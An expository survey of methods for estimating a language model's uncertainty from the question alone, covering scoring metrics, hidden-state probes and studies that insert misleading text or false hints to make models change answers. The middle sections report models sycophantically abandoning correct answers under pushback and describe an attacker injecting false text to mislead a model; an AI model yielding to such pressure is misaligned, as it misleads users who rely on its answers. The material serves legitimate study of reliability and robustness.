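# Estimating a language model's uncertainty from the user's question alone

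## Uncertainty estimation and what can be observed in deployment

Uncertainty estimation for large language models assigns a score to a model's answer, or to a question the model is about to answer. The score should be higher when an error is more likely. It is needed because models hallucinate, producing fluent, plausible statements that are false or unsupported. A user who doesn't already know the answer can't easily tell, for example, that a date is wrong. If the score tracks errors, software can use it to withhold a doubtful answer or pass the question to a person.

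Suppose a user asks a chat assistant, "When did the Forth Bridge open?" The railway bridge near Edinburgh opened in 1890, but the assistant has not been given the correct answer to check its reply against. To estimate how reliable the reply is, the system can use the words of the question. If it runs the model itself, it can also use the numbers the model computes while reading the question and writing the reply. It can also ask the model the same question again to see whether the year changes.

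### From question to answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the question into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, drawing on that position and the ones before it. The vector at a given layer and position is a hidden state. From the final hidden state at the last position the model computes a logit for each token in its vocabulary: a raw score for that token as the next one. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities,

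p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where z(v) is the logit of token v and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next, until an end marker comes up.

If the model gives "18" a probability of 0.9 and then "90" a probability of 0.8, the answer "1890" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Software that always picks the most probable token will normally get the same answer every time, while software that draws tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities, can get 1890 on one try and 1883 on the next.

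A language model discards some information between its internal computation and its finished answer. For example, logits of 12 and 10 for two rival tokens give the same probabilities (0.88 and 0.12, ignoring other tokens) as logits of 3 and 1, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) trace such losses from the inside of the model to the meaning of the finished answer. They conclude that an estimator that reads an earlier stage has at least as much information as one that reads a later stage, though it may not be able to use that information.

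### Two kinds of uncertainty and no agreed definition

If a model's training data contained few mentions of the Forth Bridge, the model may spread its probability over 1883, 1890 and 1897 when asked what year the bridge opened. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from what the model has not learned and that more training data would reduce it. Asking when "the bridge over the Forth" opened also creates aleatoric uncertainty, because the question itself is ambiguous. It could refer to the railway bridge of 1890, the road bridge of 1964 or the Queensferry Crossing of 2017, so a model that has learned all three dates may still give different years on different tries.

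There is a standard formula for the split, which Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, set out as follows. Treat the model's parameters as uncertain, and measure spread by entropy, which grows as probability spreads more evenly over the alternatives. Then

total entropy = average entropy with the parameters fixed + mutual information between answer and parameters.

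The average entropy is the aleatoric part, because knowing the parameters better does not remove it. The mutual information is the epistemic part, which is large when different plausible versions of the model disagree. Computing it requires many versions of the model, but a deployed assistant normally has only one, with billions of parameters. For language models, the formula is therefore more useful for thinking about uncertainty than for calculating it.

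The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on context. "The bridge over the Forth" is no longer ambiguous if the user was just asking about trains. In *The Origins of Stochasticity*, Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) call the division too crude for language models and propose four sources of uncertainty instead: the input, the parameters, the token probabilities and the procedure that picks tokens. Most uncertainty scores mix the two kinds. According to *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), this makes the scores less reliable for predicting errors on ambiguous questions, and there is a formal limit on how far agreement among answers can separate the two kinds.

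Researchers also disagree on what uncertainty is when the output is text. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe it as the variance of the answers a model could give. Liang and colleagues define it as the spread of the model's predictions at any chosen stage, and add that it has no true value to check a score against. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, say there is "no universally accepted definition" and use a practical one, in which an estimator is any function that takes a question and an answer and returns a number, and a good estimator gives right answers lower numbers than wrong ones. Some estimators instead score the question alone, so two different answers to the same question, such as "1890" and "1883", would get the same score.

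Most researchers in the field test their methods against the correctness of the model's answers, so the results depend on who or what marks those answers. An exact-match rule marks "March 1890" wrong if the reference answer is "1890". Bakman and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to mark the answers. Zhu, Liu and Zhu, in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, accept an answer if its word overlap with the reference exceeds 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under that rule, "The bridge opened in 1891" would pass if the reference were "The bridge opened in 1890", since four of the five words match. Some of an estimator's apparent failures may therefore be due to noise in the marking.

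### Measuring how well a score predicts errors

The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one.

| Answer | Uncertainty score | Marked |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | right |
| B | 0.25 | right |
| C | 0.40 | wrong |
| D | 0.60 | right |
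| E | 0.80 | wrong |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs. E scores above all three right answers, and C scores above A and B but below D, so the estimator ranks five of the six pairs correctly. The AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking would give 1 and guessing would give 0.5. Suppose C had scored 0.05. It would then be a confident error, a wrong answer to which the estimator gives a low score, and it would rank below all three right answers. The AUROC would drop to 3/6, no better than guessing, even though E would still score above all three right answers.

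The prediction rejection ratio, PRR, measures how much one gains by throwing out the most uncertain answers first. With nothing rejected, three of the five answers are right, an accuracy of 0.60. Rejecting E leaves 0.75, rejecting D as well leaves 0.67, and rejecting C or more leaves 1. The average over the five steps, from no rejections to four, is 0.803. An oracle that rejected the two wrong answers first would average 0.87, and random rejection would stay at 0.60. PRR is the share of the possible gain that the score achieves:

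PRR = (0.803 − 0.60) / (0.87 − 0.60) ≈ 0.75.

A score of 0 means no better than random rejection, and 1 means as good as the oracle. In practice, the two measures rank methods in nearly the same order. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) cites rank correlations between 0.9 and 0.98 on several question sets.

Kang and colleagues tested sixteen methods on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, using the small open model Llama-3-8B. Semantic entropy, which measures the spread of sampled answers after grouping those with the same meaning, had an AUROC of 0.799 and a PRR of 0.652. A method based on attention patterns inside the model had an AUROC of 0.523 and a PRR of 0.092. On school mathematics, its PRR was slightly negative, which means that rejecting answers at random would have worked better.

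An average AUROC can hide large differences between benchmarks. *Pinocchio* (2026), an estimator for models that expose only their text, has an AUROC of 0.616 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and 0.995 on another benchmark, LiveBench. Answer accuracy on each benchmark does not explain the variation.

AUROC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Calibration concerns their values, read as confidence. If the scores are calibrated, 70% of the answers that get 70% confidence are right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's number of answers. If ten answers get 90% confidence and seven are right, the gap is 0.2. If ten more get 50% and five are right, the gap is 0. The calibration error over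 the twenty is 0.1.

A score can be well calibrated and still be useless for ranking. If all five answers in the table get a confidence of 0.60, the accuracy of the whole set, the calibration error is zero but the AUROC is 0.5. A score can also rank well and be poorly calibrated, which is easier to fix. Rescaling the values without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so one can fit a curve on answers already marked right or wrong and use it to correct the values afterwards. *Pinocchio* does this, but on subject areas absent from its training, rescaling restored the calibration and not the lost ability to tell right answers from wrong. Some researchers prefer a single number that reflects both properties. The main measure in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) is the Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer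 counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

### Four levels of information and what they cost

Zhu and colleagues sort uncertainty estimators into four levels by how much of the model's output they use before giving a score. They measure the computation each level needs in generations, where one generation is one complete answer. For each level, the table gives the number of generations, the tokens used, and the AUROC they measured for Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on the question set CoQA.

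| What the estimator sees | Cost in generations | Tokens generated | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0 | 0 | 0.724 |
| The question and the start of an answer | the fraction of the answer written so far | 16.3 | 0.791 |
| The question and one full answer | 1 | 19.4 | 0.793 |
| The question and several full answers | one for each answer | 195.9 | 0.754 |

The first row is MetaUE, a small predictor that its developers train before deployment. The scores for a partial and a full answer come from the size of the model's largest logits, and the last row is semantic entropy. MetaUE requires no generations, but it does require some computation, because a separate two-billion-parameter model has to process the question. This takes a single pass, and the score is ready before the assistant starts its answer.

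The method that used ten times the tokens had a lower AUROC. In theory, more information cannot worsen the ideal score, which is the probability of error given everything the estimator has seen, but each row reports a particular method, which may use that information poorly. The ranking also changes with the dataset and model. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, semantic entropy had a slightly higher AUROC than the full-answer score (0.761 to 0.751). On CoQA with another small model, Gemma4-4B, its AUROC was lower than even MetaUE's (0.676 to 0.709). Zhu and colleagues point out another drawback of a score computed from several answers, which is that it describes the whole set and does not indicate whether the answer shown to the user is reliable.

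These figures show fairly well how much computation the methods need relative to each other. They are a less reliable guide to how well an assistant would do on the Forth Bridge question, because all three question sets in the study supply a passage in which the model can find the answer. An assistant given only the question would have to rely on its memory.

### Access to the model

Uncertainty estimators differ in how much output they receive and in how much access they have to the model's internals. Kang and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access provides only text. Gray-box access adds some numbers, typically token probabilities or logits. White-box access provides everything, including hidden states, and in practice requires running the model oneself. Kang and colleagues could not apply the methods that read internal states to GPT-4o-mini because OpenAI offers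 it only as a service. OpenAI does not have this restriction, so the available methods depend on who operates the model.

The two scales are independent. A probe, a small classifier that learns to predict from hidden states whether the answer will be correct, can work before the model generates anything, but it needs white-box access. Asking the model to state its confidence takes one answer and needs only text. Semantic entropy needs several answers. Its original form also needs token probabilities, but another version counts how often each meaning occurs and needs only the text.

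Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct, giving them progressively more information about the model. On TriviaQA, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a classifier that used the meanings of the model's main answer and twenty sampled answers reached an AUROC of 0.871. Adding token probabilities raised it to 0.884, and adding hidden states raised it to 0.908. Including each model component's separate contribution to those hidden states raised it only to 0.910. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, all these additions together raised the AUROC from 0.796 to 0.807. Deeper access therefore gave real but small gains, at least for a system that already generates twenty extra answers. Hidden states may help more when a system cannot generate those answers, but the experiment does not measure that case.

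### What "question-only" permits and excludes

A "question-only" method takes the user's question as its only outside input, but can use any amount of computation. It may read the model's hidden states, sample twenty answers, reword the question, or have the model write alternative answers and compare them with its own. All four levels of information are therefore available, though using them takes computation. For example, each reworded question that the model answers requires another generation. A predictor trained earlier on other questions with known answers is also allowed, because it doesn't supply an answer to the current question.

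The system cannot use an answer key for the question, a reference document or a web search. It also cannot use an adversarial prompt, which is text that someone has written to make the model change its answer or to make its uncertainty scores misleading. It can, however, generate its own challenge from the question.

Uncertainty estimates can be accurate without using outside documents. Kang and colleagues' tests included a method that checks answers with Google searches. On TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, it reached an AUROC of 0.672, compared with 0.799 for semantic entropy, which uses no outside source. With GPT-4o-mini the gap was narrower, 0.779 compared with 0.813, and a better search tool might well reverse the order.

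## What adversarial prompts measure and why deployment lacks them

Researchers use adversarial prompts to test how easily misleading text changes a language model's answer. They ask a question, ask it again with misleading text added, and compare the two answers. Suppose a model answers that the Forth Bridge opened in 1890, but switches to 1883 when the prompt includes "The true answer is 1883". The switch suggests that the model was uncertain about the date. The share of answers that change across many questions gives a rate for the model. The share that change across several misleading texts for the same question gives an uncertainty score for that one answer.

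### Counting changed answers

Dang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Response Uncertainty in MLLMs*, call this share the misleading rate. They compute it separately for answers that were right at first and answers that were wrong. For the right ones,

misleading rate (right to wrong) = (answers right at first and wrong after the misleading text) / (answers right at first).

For the wrong ones, the added text names the correct answer, and the rate is the share of wrong answers that become right.

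Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. If false hints turn four of those six answers wrong, the right-to-wrong rate is 4/6, or 0.67. If true hints correct three of the four wrong answers, the wrong-to-right rate is 3/4, or 0.75. A better model that got nine questions right would also have a right-to-wrong rate of 0.67 if false hints turned six of those answers wrong. The rate measures how often false hints turn right answers wrong, regardless of how many answers were right at first.

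Dang and colleagues tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They asked twelve open models with 2.8 to 34 billion parameters questions from nine benchmarks, then asked again with an added sentence that said a particular answer was correct. On average, false hints reversed 65% of right answers, and true hints corrected 83% of wrong ones. The gap fits the idea that models are less confident in their wrong answers, but models may also be easier to move towards the truth than away from it.

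They then collected about 2,500 questions on which a false hint had misled at least six of the twelve open models, and added five closed models to the test. The hints made GPT-4o change 27% of its right answers on the questions that had misled six open models and 78% on those that had misled all twelve. GPT-4o was not used to choose the questions, so different models seem to share some weaknesses. Hints that named no answer also misled models. One such hint, given with a picture of a blue bus, was that blue buses are rare in cities.

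The misleading test is appealing because it needs only two answers. Dang and colleagues also measured uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly and counting how often the most common answer appeared, which took 5 to 15 answers to settle. Models with higher misleading rates tended to be less consistent and less accurate. However, Dang and colleagues concede that users seldom mislead a model on purpose, so their results describe a worst case.

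### Misleading text written from the known answer

Fastowski, Prenkaj and colleagues applied a similar test to factual recall in *Injecting Falsehoods* (2025). They imagined an attacker who sits between the user and the model and adds text to the question. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets, kept those that a model answered correctly without interference, and tried three kinds of added text on seven models. On average, an instruction to answer incorrectly made 55% of the answers wrong, a false sentence about the topic made 43% wrong, and an unrelated sentence made 26% wrong.

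Fastowski and colleagues used the answer key both to select the questions and to write the false sentences for the attack. They gave GPT-4o each question with its correct answer, and it wrote a true sentence containing that answer, for example that Angola gained independence from Portugal in 1975. They then replaced the answer with a false one of the same kind, changing Portugal to Spain.

The false sentences often left the model's token probabilities almost unchanged. On TriviaQA, they made 69% of Phi-3.5-mini's answers wrong, while the average entropy of its token probabilities went from 0.21 to 0.19. The instruction to answer incorrectly raised the average entropy to 0.60. Added text can therefore produce errors that look as certain as right answers, and an attacker can also target the uncertainty score directly. Classifiers that combined three measures based on token probabilities could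 still tell altered questions from unaltered ones, with average AUROCs between 0.87 and 0.95 depending on the kind of text added.

Wrong answers can also be used as multiple-choice options. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested six models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote three distractors, which are plausible answers that conflict with the correct one. The models answered each question and stated their confidence twice, first seeing only the question and then also seeing the three distractors and the correct answer in random order.

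| Model | Accuracy, question only | Accuracy, with options | Calibration error, question only | Calibration error, with options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 73% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 47% | 0.750 | 0.320 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 45% | 0.799 | 0.367 |

Calibration improved greatly when the models were given answer options, but mainly because they got more answers right. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, GPT-4o-mini's average confidence fell only from about 0.83 without options to 0.79 with them, while its accuracy rose by 39 points. Accuracy rose partly because the correct answer was now among the options, where a random guess would pick it a quarter of the time.

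Chhikara concludes that larger models are more prone to distraction, because harmful changes made up 8% of GPT-4o's combined helpful and harmful changes and about 5% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But the misleading rate was higher for the smaller model. GPT-4o lost 137 of roughly 1,520 right answers, or 9%, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 67 of roughly 240, or 28%. Harmful changes made up a larger share of GPT-4o's total because it had fewer wrong answers that the options could correct.

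### Why a deployed assistant lacks the test

A user who asks when the Forth Bridge opened doesn't supply a date, true or false. The system could invent a date and challenge the assistant with it, but it can't check whether that date is false without an answer key. The challenge is still informative if the date is true, because a model that switches from a wrong answer to the right one also shows that its first answer was easy to change.

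A wrong answer can mislead a model even if it is not the most tempting one, as long as it is a possible answer. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, inserted a wrong answer between two readings of a multiple-choice question. When it was the model's favourite wrong option, 66.5% of right answers changed. When it was a wrong option picked at random, 60.7% did. The rate fell to 15.2% when the text named an option that was not on the list. Writing misleading text by hand takes work, however. Dang and colleagues asked people to write subtle hints, and each hint took them about four minutes. GPT-4o took about five seconds. Both the people and GPT-4o had the correct answer when they wrote the hints.

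The problem is easier if the possible answers form a short, fixed list. Jawad and Caragea (2026), in *CaliDist*, worked with classification tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their system takes the labels that the model did not choose and inserts each into a ready-made misleading template. It then computes

instability = the average, over all misleading prompts, of the confidence in the new answer if the answer changed and 0 if it did not.

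If one of two misleading prompts changes the answer to a label with confidence 0.9, and the other leaves it unchanged, the instability is 0.45. The system combines the instability with the shift in confidence and uses the result to scale down the original confidence. Across seven benchmarks and six models, this cut the average calibration error from 23% to 7%. The method counts as question-only because it needs no answer key for the current question, but it does need someone to write the templates and a set of questions with known answers to fit the scaling. A question about a date has no list of labels, so the model would have to write the distractors itself.

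A prompt that works on one model may fail on another. Dang and colleagues tried eleven phrasings of the false hint on eleven models. A hint that attributed the false answer to GPT-4 reversed 96% of the right answers from Yi-VL-6b and 5% of those from Phi-3-vision. Another phrasing reversed 45% of Phi-3-vision's right answers. The hint's position also mattered. Across twelve models, the average reversal rate was 57% with the hint before the question and 79% with it after, a difference that Dang and colleagues call negligible. A threshold set with one phrasing on one model would therefore be of little use with other phrasings or models. Published tests often don't measure this sensitivity. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) reports that several benchmarks of how models respond to pushback each use a fixed wording.

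The test also requires more computation. Jawad and Caragea's method uses three possible labels and two templates for each unchosen one, so it makes four more calls to the model for every question. Developers can avoid these calls during deployment by running the test in advance on questions with known answers, but they then rely on a predictor trained on questions other than the user's.

Challenging a model can also make its answers in that conversation worse. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 200 TriviaQA questions and then followed up in several ways. The model initially answered 119 questions correctly. When the follow-up said only that the answer seemed wrong, the model changed 71 of the 119 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12 of the 81 wrong ones, so accuracy fell from about 60% to 30%. When the follow-up stated a wrong answer, the model abandoned 77 right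 answers and corrected one wrong one. A system can protect the user from this by running the challenge in a separate copy of the conversation and discarding that copy afterwards, but this still takes extra computation.

### What a changed answer indicates

The test is useful for detecting errors only if models abandon wrong answers more readily than right ones. Some evidence suggests they do. In *CaliDist*, accuracy was often above 80% to 90% where instability was low, and it fell sharply as instability rose. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave models texts that contradicted their answers. The models followed the text on 83% of the questions they had first answered wrong and 57% of those they had answered right.

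The second result is weaker than it looks, because both kinds of answer usually changed after one challenge. If a changed answer gets an uncertainty score of 1 and an unchanged one gets 0, with ties counted as half, these rates give an AUROC of about 0.63, only a little better than guessing.

In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined how far changes in a model's answers depend on its uncertainty. They asked seven models each multiple-choice question 50 or 100 times, and called a model certain about a question if it always chose the same option. They then offered the model a new, wrong option and asked it to keep its answer or switch. The table gives the percentage of answers that the models switched.

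| Questions | Seven models, certain | Seven models, uncertain | GPT-5.4, certain | GPT-5.4, uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis | 29.0 | 39.6 | 16.6 | 18.1 |
| Medical treatment | 24.5 | 35.1 | 9.8 | 16.3 |
| Economics | 10.1 | 37.6 | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| Business | 16.2 | 29.9 | 13.9 | 29.9 |

Uncertain answers switched more often in every row, but certain answers are so common that they can still account for most of the switches. GPT-5.4 was uncertain on roughly 10% of the economics questions. Out of 1,000 economics questions, about 50 of the 900 certain answers would switch, along with about 22 of the 100 uncertain ones. About 70% of the switches would come from questions on which the model had been completely consistent.

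Guo and colleagues attribute the switches under certainty to sycophancy, which is deference to what a user believes or wants. They found more switching when the new option was plausible, and generally more when the prompt attributed it to an expert. But the effect does not require a user. In Hu and Qu's experiment on six small models, with at most nine billion parameters, 66.5% of right answers changed after a bare assertion attributed to no one, compared with 10.3% after a plain request to double-check. The assertion reversed 52% to 70% of first answers even when the model had given them a probability above 0.99.

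Newer and larger models show a similar pattern. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), Shapira, Cheng and Orgad gave false claims to GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models followed a claim from an apparently credible source more often than one from the user. It made little difference whether the prompt said that the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. Shapira and colleagues conclude that deference to users is part of a general tendency to revise answers in response to new text. If so, a model that changes its answer may have had a good one but given the new claim too much weight.

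Sometimes a model changes its answer only because it was told to. When Fastowski and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to answer incorrectly, its accuracy on questions it had answered correctly fell to about 15%, lower than that of any other model they tested. They suggest it may simply be very good at following instructions. Training can also change the right-to-wrong rate without teaching the model many new facts. After Dang and colleagues trained their twelve open models on 2,000 examples with misleading hints, the rate for hints that named a false answer fell to 7%, while accuracy rose by only about 5 points on their own benchmark and 1 point on two others.

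A model that rarely changes its answer may be resisting good evidence as well as bad. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, where a model gives up a right answer under pushback that contains no new information, from rational updating, where it corrects a wrong answer when relevant evidence arrives. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted a suggestion that contradicted their answer. In half of the questions, the first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from the user and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78%. When the suggestion came from a source that the prompt described as reliable, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 was harder both to mislead and to correct, so an unchanged answer from it is weaker evidence that the answer is right.

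Confidence does not settle which explanation applies. In *Who Flips?* (2026), answers that contained more hedging at the start were more likely to change under counterarguments, as one would expect if weak knowledge caused the change. In Hu and Qu's tests, however, initial confidence was a weak predictor of which right answers would change (median AUROC 0.62). *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports the reverse of the usual pattern for Qwen2.5-7B, whose changed answers had started with higher confidence than the ones that persuasion did not change. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that models were generally less confident when they followed a distractor, but under one framing of the instructions Claude often followed distractors with high confidence.

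*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, changed right answers most often when their confidence was low, at a rate of 9.3%. But confidence predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.57. A challenge could therefore pick out low-confidence answers and still miss many of the wrong ones.

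When a model changes its answer, it usually gives the new one a high probability. The models in Hu and Qu's study gave their new wrong answers an average probability of 0.92. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) found a similar effect in InternVL3-8B, a model that reads images and text. Before persuasion, the model gave 98.9% of the wrong target answers a probability below 25%. After four rounds of persuasion, 28.7% of them were in the highest confidence range. A system that challenged an answer but scored only the final reply would lose the evidence of uncertainty that the change provided.

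Some mistakes persist when the model is challenged. Tran retested Qwen2.5-7B on the 81 questions it still got wrong after one request to answer again. Further requests, up to the fifth turn, corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. Telling the model the correct answer fixed between 75% and 95%, depending on the phrasing, but a system with only the user's question does not have that answer. Given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had answered correctly both times.

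## Predicting failure from the model's internal state before it answers

Challenging a model requires at least two answers, the one it gives at first and the one it gives under pressure. A probe on the model's hidden state for the question works without either answer, but it requires white-box access. Most versions also require some questions on which developers have already marked the model's answers right or wrong.

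### Taking the hidden state

Before a language model answers a question such as "When did the Forth Bridge open?", the software passes the whole question through the model in one step, called prefill, and copies each layer's vector at the last position. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), this gives 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question, one from the input and one from each of the model's 28 layers.

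The software uses the last position because the vector there can contain information from every word of the question. Chat software adds a few tokens after the question to mark where the assistant's turn begins. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tried all of these closing positions and kept whichever predicted best on validation questions, since their results were sensitive to the choice.

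### The difference-of-means probe

The simplest probe needs only two averages. Developers let the model answer a set of questions with known answers and mark the results. They average the hidden states of the questions it got right, which gives μ(true), and of those it got wrong, which gives μ(false). The direction from the second average to the first is

w = μ(true) − μ(false).

The score of a new question is the distance of its hidden state h along this direction, measured from the midpoint m between the two averages:

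score(h) = (h − m) · w / ‖w‖.

The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

Suppose that hidden states had only two coordinates. The model answered three questions correctly, with hidden states (4, 3), (6, 3) and (5, 6), and three incorrectly, with hidden states (1, 1), (3, 0) and (2, −1). The averages are (5, 4) and (2, 0). Their difference is w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint is (3.5, 2). A new question with hidden state (4, 4) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, 2). Its score is (0.5 × 3 + 2 × 4) / 5 = 1.9, which puts it on the side of the right answers. A question at (3, 1) scores −1.1, which puts it on the side of the wrong answers. Reversing the sign turns the score into an uncertainty estimate.

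A question at (8, 1) would also score 1.9, although its hidden state is far from (4, 4), because differences at right angles to w don't affect the score. In a real model, the probe reduces thousands of numbers to one score. The score is a distance, so developers who want a probability have to then fit a curve to answers marked right or wrong. Many researchers instead use logistic regression, which also computes a weighted sum of the coordinates but chooses the weights to fit the right and wrong labels directly.

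### Transfer between kinds of factual question

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested the difference-of-means probe on six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 10,000 TriviaQA questions to choose a layer for each model. Early layers predicted poorly, and the AUROC levelled off around the middle layers. The best layer was 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

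They then trained each probe on other TriviaQA questions and tested it on five further sets without retraining. Three were factual: which country a city is in, what year a notable person was born, and which country won a given Olympic event. The other two were simple sums and GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

For comparison, they trained a classifier on text embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a text. A separate OpenAI model computed the embeddings from the question, without using the internal state of the model under test. They also asked each model how confident it was, as a percentage, that it could answer. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models.

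| Test questions | Probe | Text embedding | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On TriviaQA, the text embedding did slightly better than the probe. A classifier can do well there by learning that the model is weak on sport, for example. Topic no longer helps when every question is about a city. A more flexible classifier on the same embeddings showed this more clearly. For Llama-3.1-8B, it reached 0.896 on TriviaQA but only 0.560 on birth years, where the probe reached 0.722. The argument that hidden states contain information about the model's own knowledge therefore depends on the transfer results.

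For several models, stated confidence predicted failure only about as well as guessing. The main exception was Llama-3.3-70B on simple sums, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.913, higher than the probe's 0.835.

The probe needs few examples because fitting it only requires estimating two averages. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got stable results from 160 marked questions, and 2,560 did as well as the full 48,540. Fitting the probe took less than three minutes on an ordinary processor. Most of the work was running the models to collect the hidden states.

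Some models replied "I don't know" to certain questions, although the prompt had not suggested it. The probe gave these questions the lowest scores, below even those the models answered incorrectly. The wrong answers with the highest scores were often nearly correct and concerned famous people. For example, Mistral-7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892, ten years too late, and the probe gave that question one of its highest scores. The score seems to reflect how familiar the subject is to the model, which is a good but imperfect guide to whether the model has the right answer.

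The ranking of the scores transferred better than their absolute values. Ministral-8B's probe had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but with a cutoff chosen on TriviaQA, its accuracy in predicting whether answers would be right was 0.50. A probe and cutoff fitted on city questions reached an accuracy of 0.77. The directions learned from the narrow sets were mostly at right angles to one another, which suggests that some had picked up cues specific to their own questions. The direction learned from TriviaQA worked most widely, probably because its questions are so varied.

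On GSM8K, the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.60. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness have different directions, but this can't fully explain the result, because the same probe did well on sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?". GSM8K problems take several steps, and the prompts asked for the final number without written working. The models got only 11% to 44% of them right. Probes trained on GSM8K itself classified 65% to 67% of outcomes correctly, so the hidden states contained some signal, but in a different direction from the one learned from trivia questions.

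### Difficulty for people and for the model

Maths problems are easier to predict when the training questions are maths problems too. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes this way, and for Qwen2.5-Math-7B they reached an AUROC of 0.85 on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and 0.78 on GSM8K. (In both cases success meant that the most common of five sampled answers was right.)

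A probe could predict a model's failures by recognising problems that everybody finds hard. To separate difficulty for people from difficulty for the model, Lugoloobi and colleagues used about 4,000 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) with difficulty ratings based on the results of large numbers of school students. The ratings work much like chess ratings, so a problem rates as harder if even strong students fail it. The researchers also measured how often each model solved each problem. They then trained one set of probes to predict the human rating and another to predict the model's own success rate, both from the same hidden states.

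They scored the probes by Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the predicted and actual orders agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was between 0.83 and 0.87 for human difficulty, but only between 0.40 and 0.64 for the models' own success rates. A model's hidden state is thus a better guide to how hard people find a problem than to how often the model will solve it. Part of the gap may be noise, since the success rates for GPT-OSS-20B came from only five attempts per problem. But the correlation still reached only 0.64 for the two Qwen models, which made 50 attempts per problem.

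Although they rely on the weaker signal, probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results were better than the human ratings at predicting which AMC problems the model would fail, at every level of reasoning effort.

### Simpler explanations for a good score

A high AUROC doesn't by itself show that a probe has detected anything about the model's knowledge. Hidden states contain information about prompt length, and long programming tasks, for example, tend to be harder. A probe that had learned only to associate long prompts with failure would therefore still beat guessing. Such a probe would wrongly predict success on short but difficult questions, and developers could replace it with a word count.

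Di Cicco (2026) tested this explanation directly in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 wrote code for 444 tasks from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and passed 40% of them at the first attempt. A logistic-regression probe on the hidden state at the last prompt token predicted which tasks the model would pass with an AUROC of 0.881, averaged over 50 random splits into training and test tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, and more flexible models using only length did no better.

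Di Cicco then removed length from the hidden states by using a straight-line fit to predict each of the 2,560 coordinates from the number of prompt tokens, and subtracting the prediction. The probe still reached 0.842 on what was left, so length accounts for little of its success.

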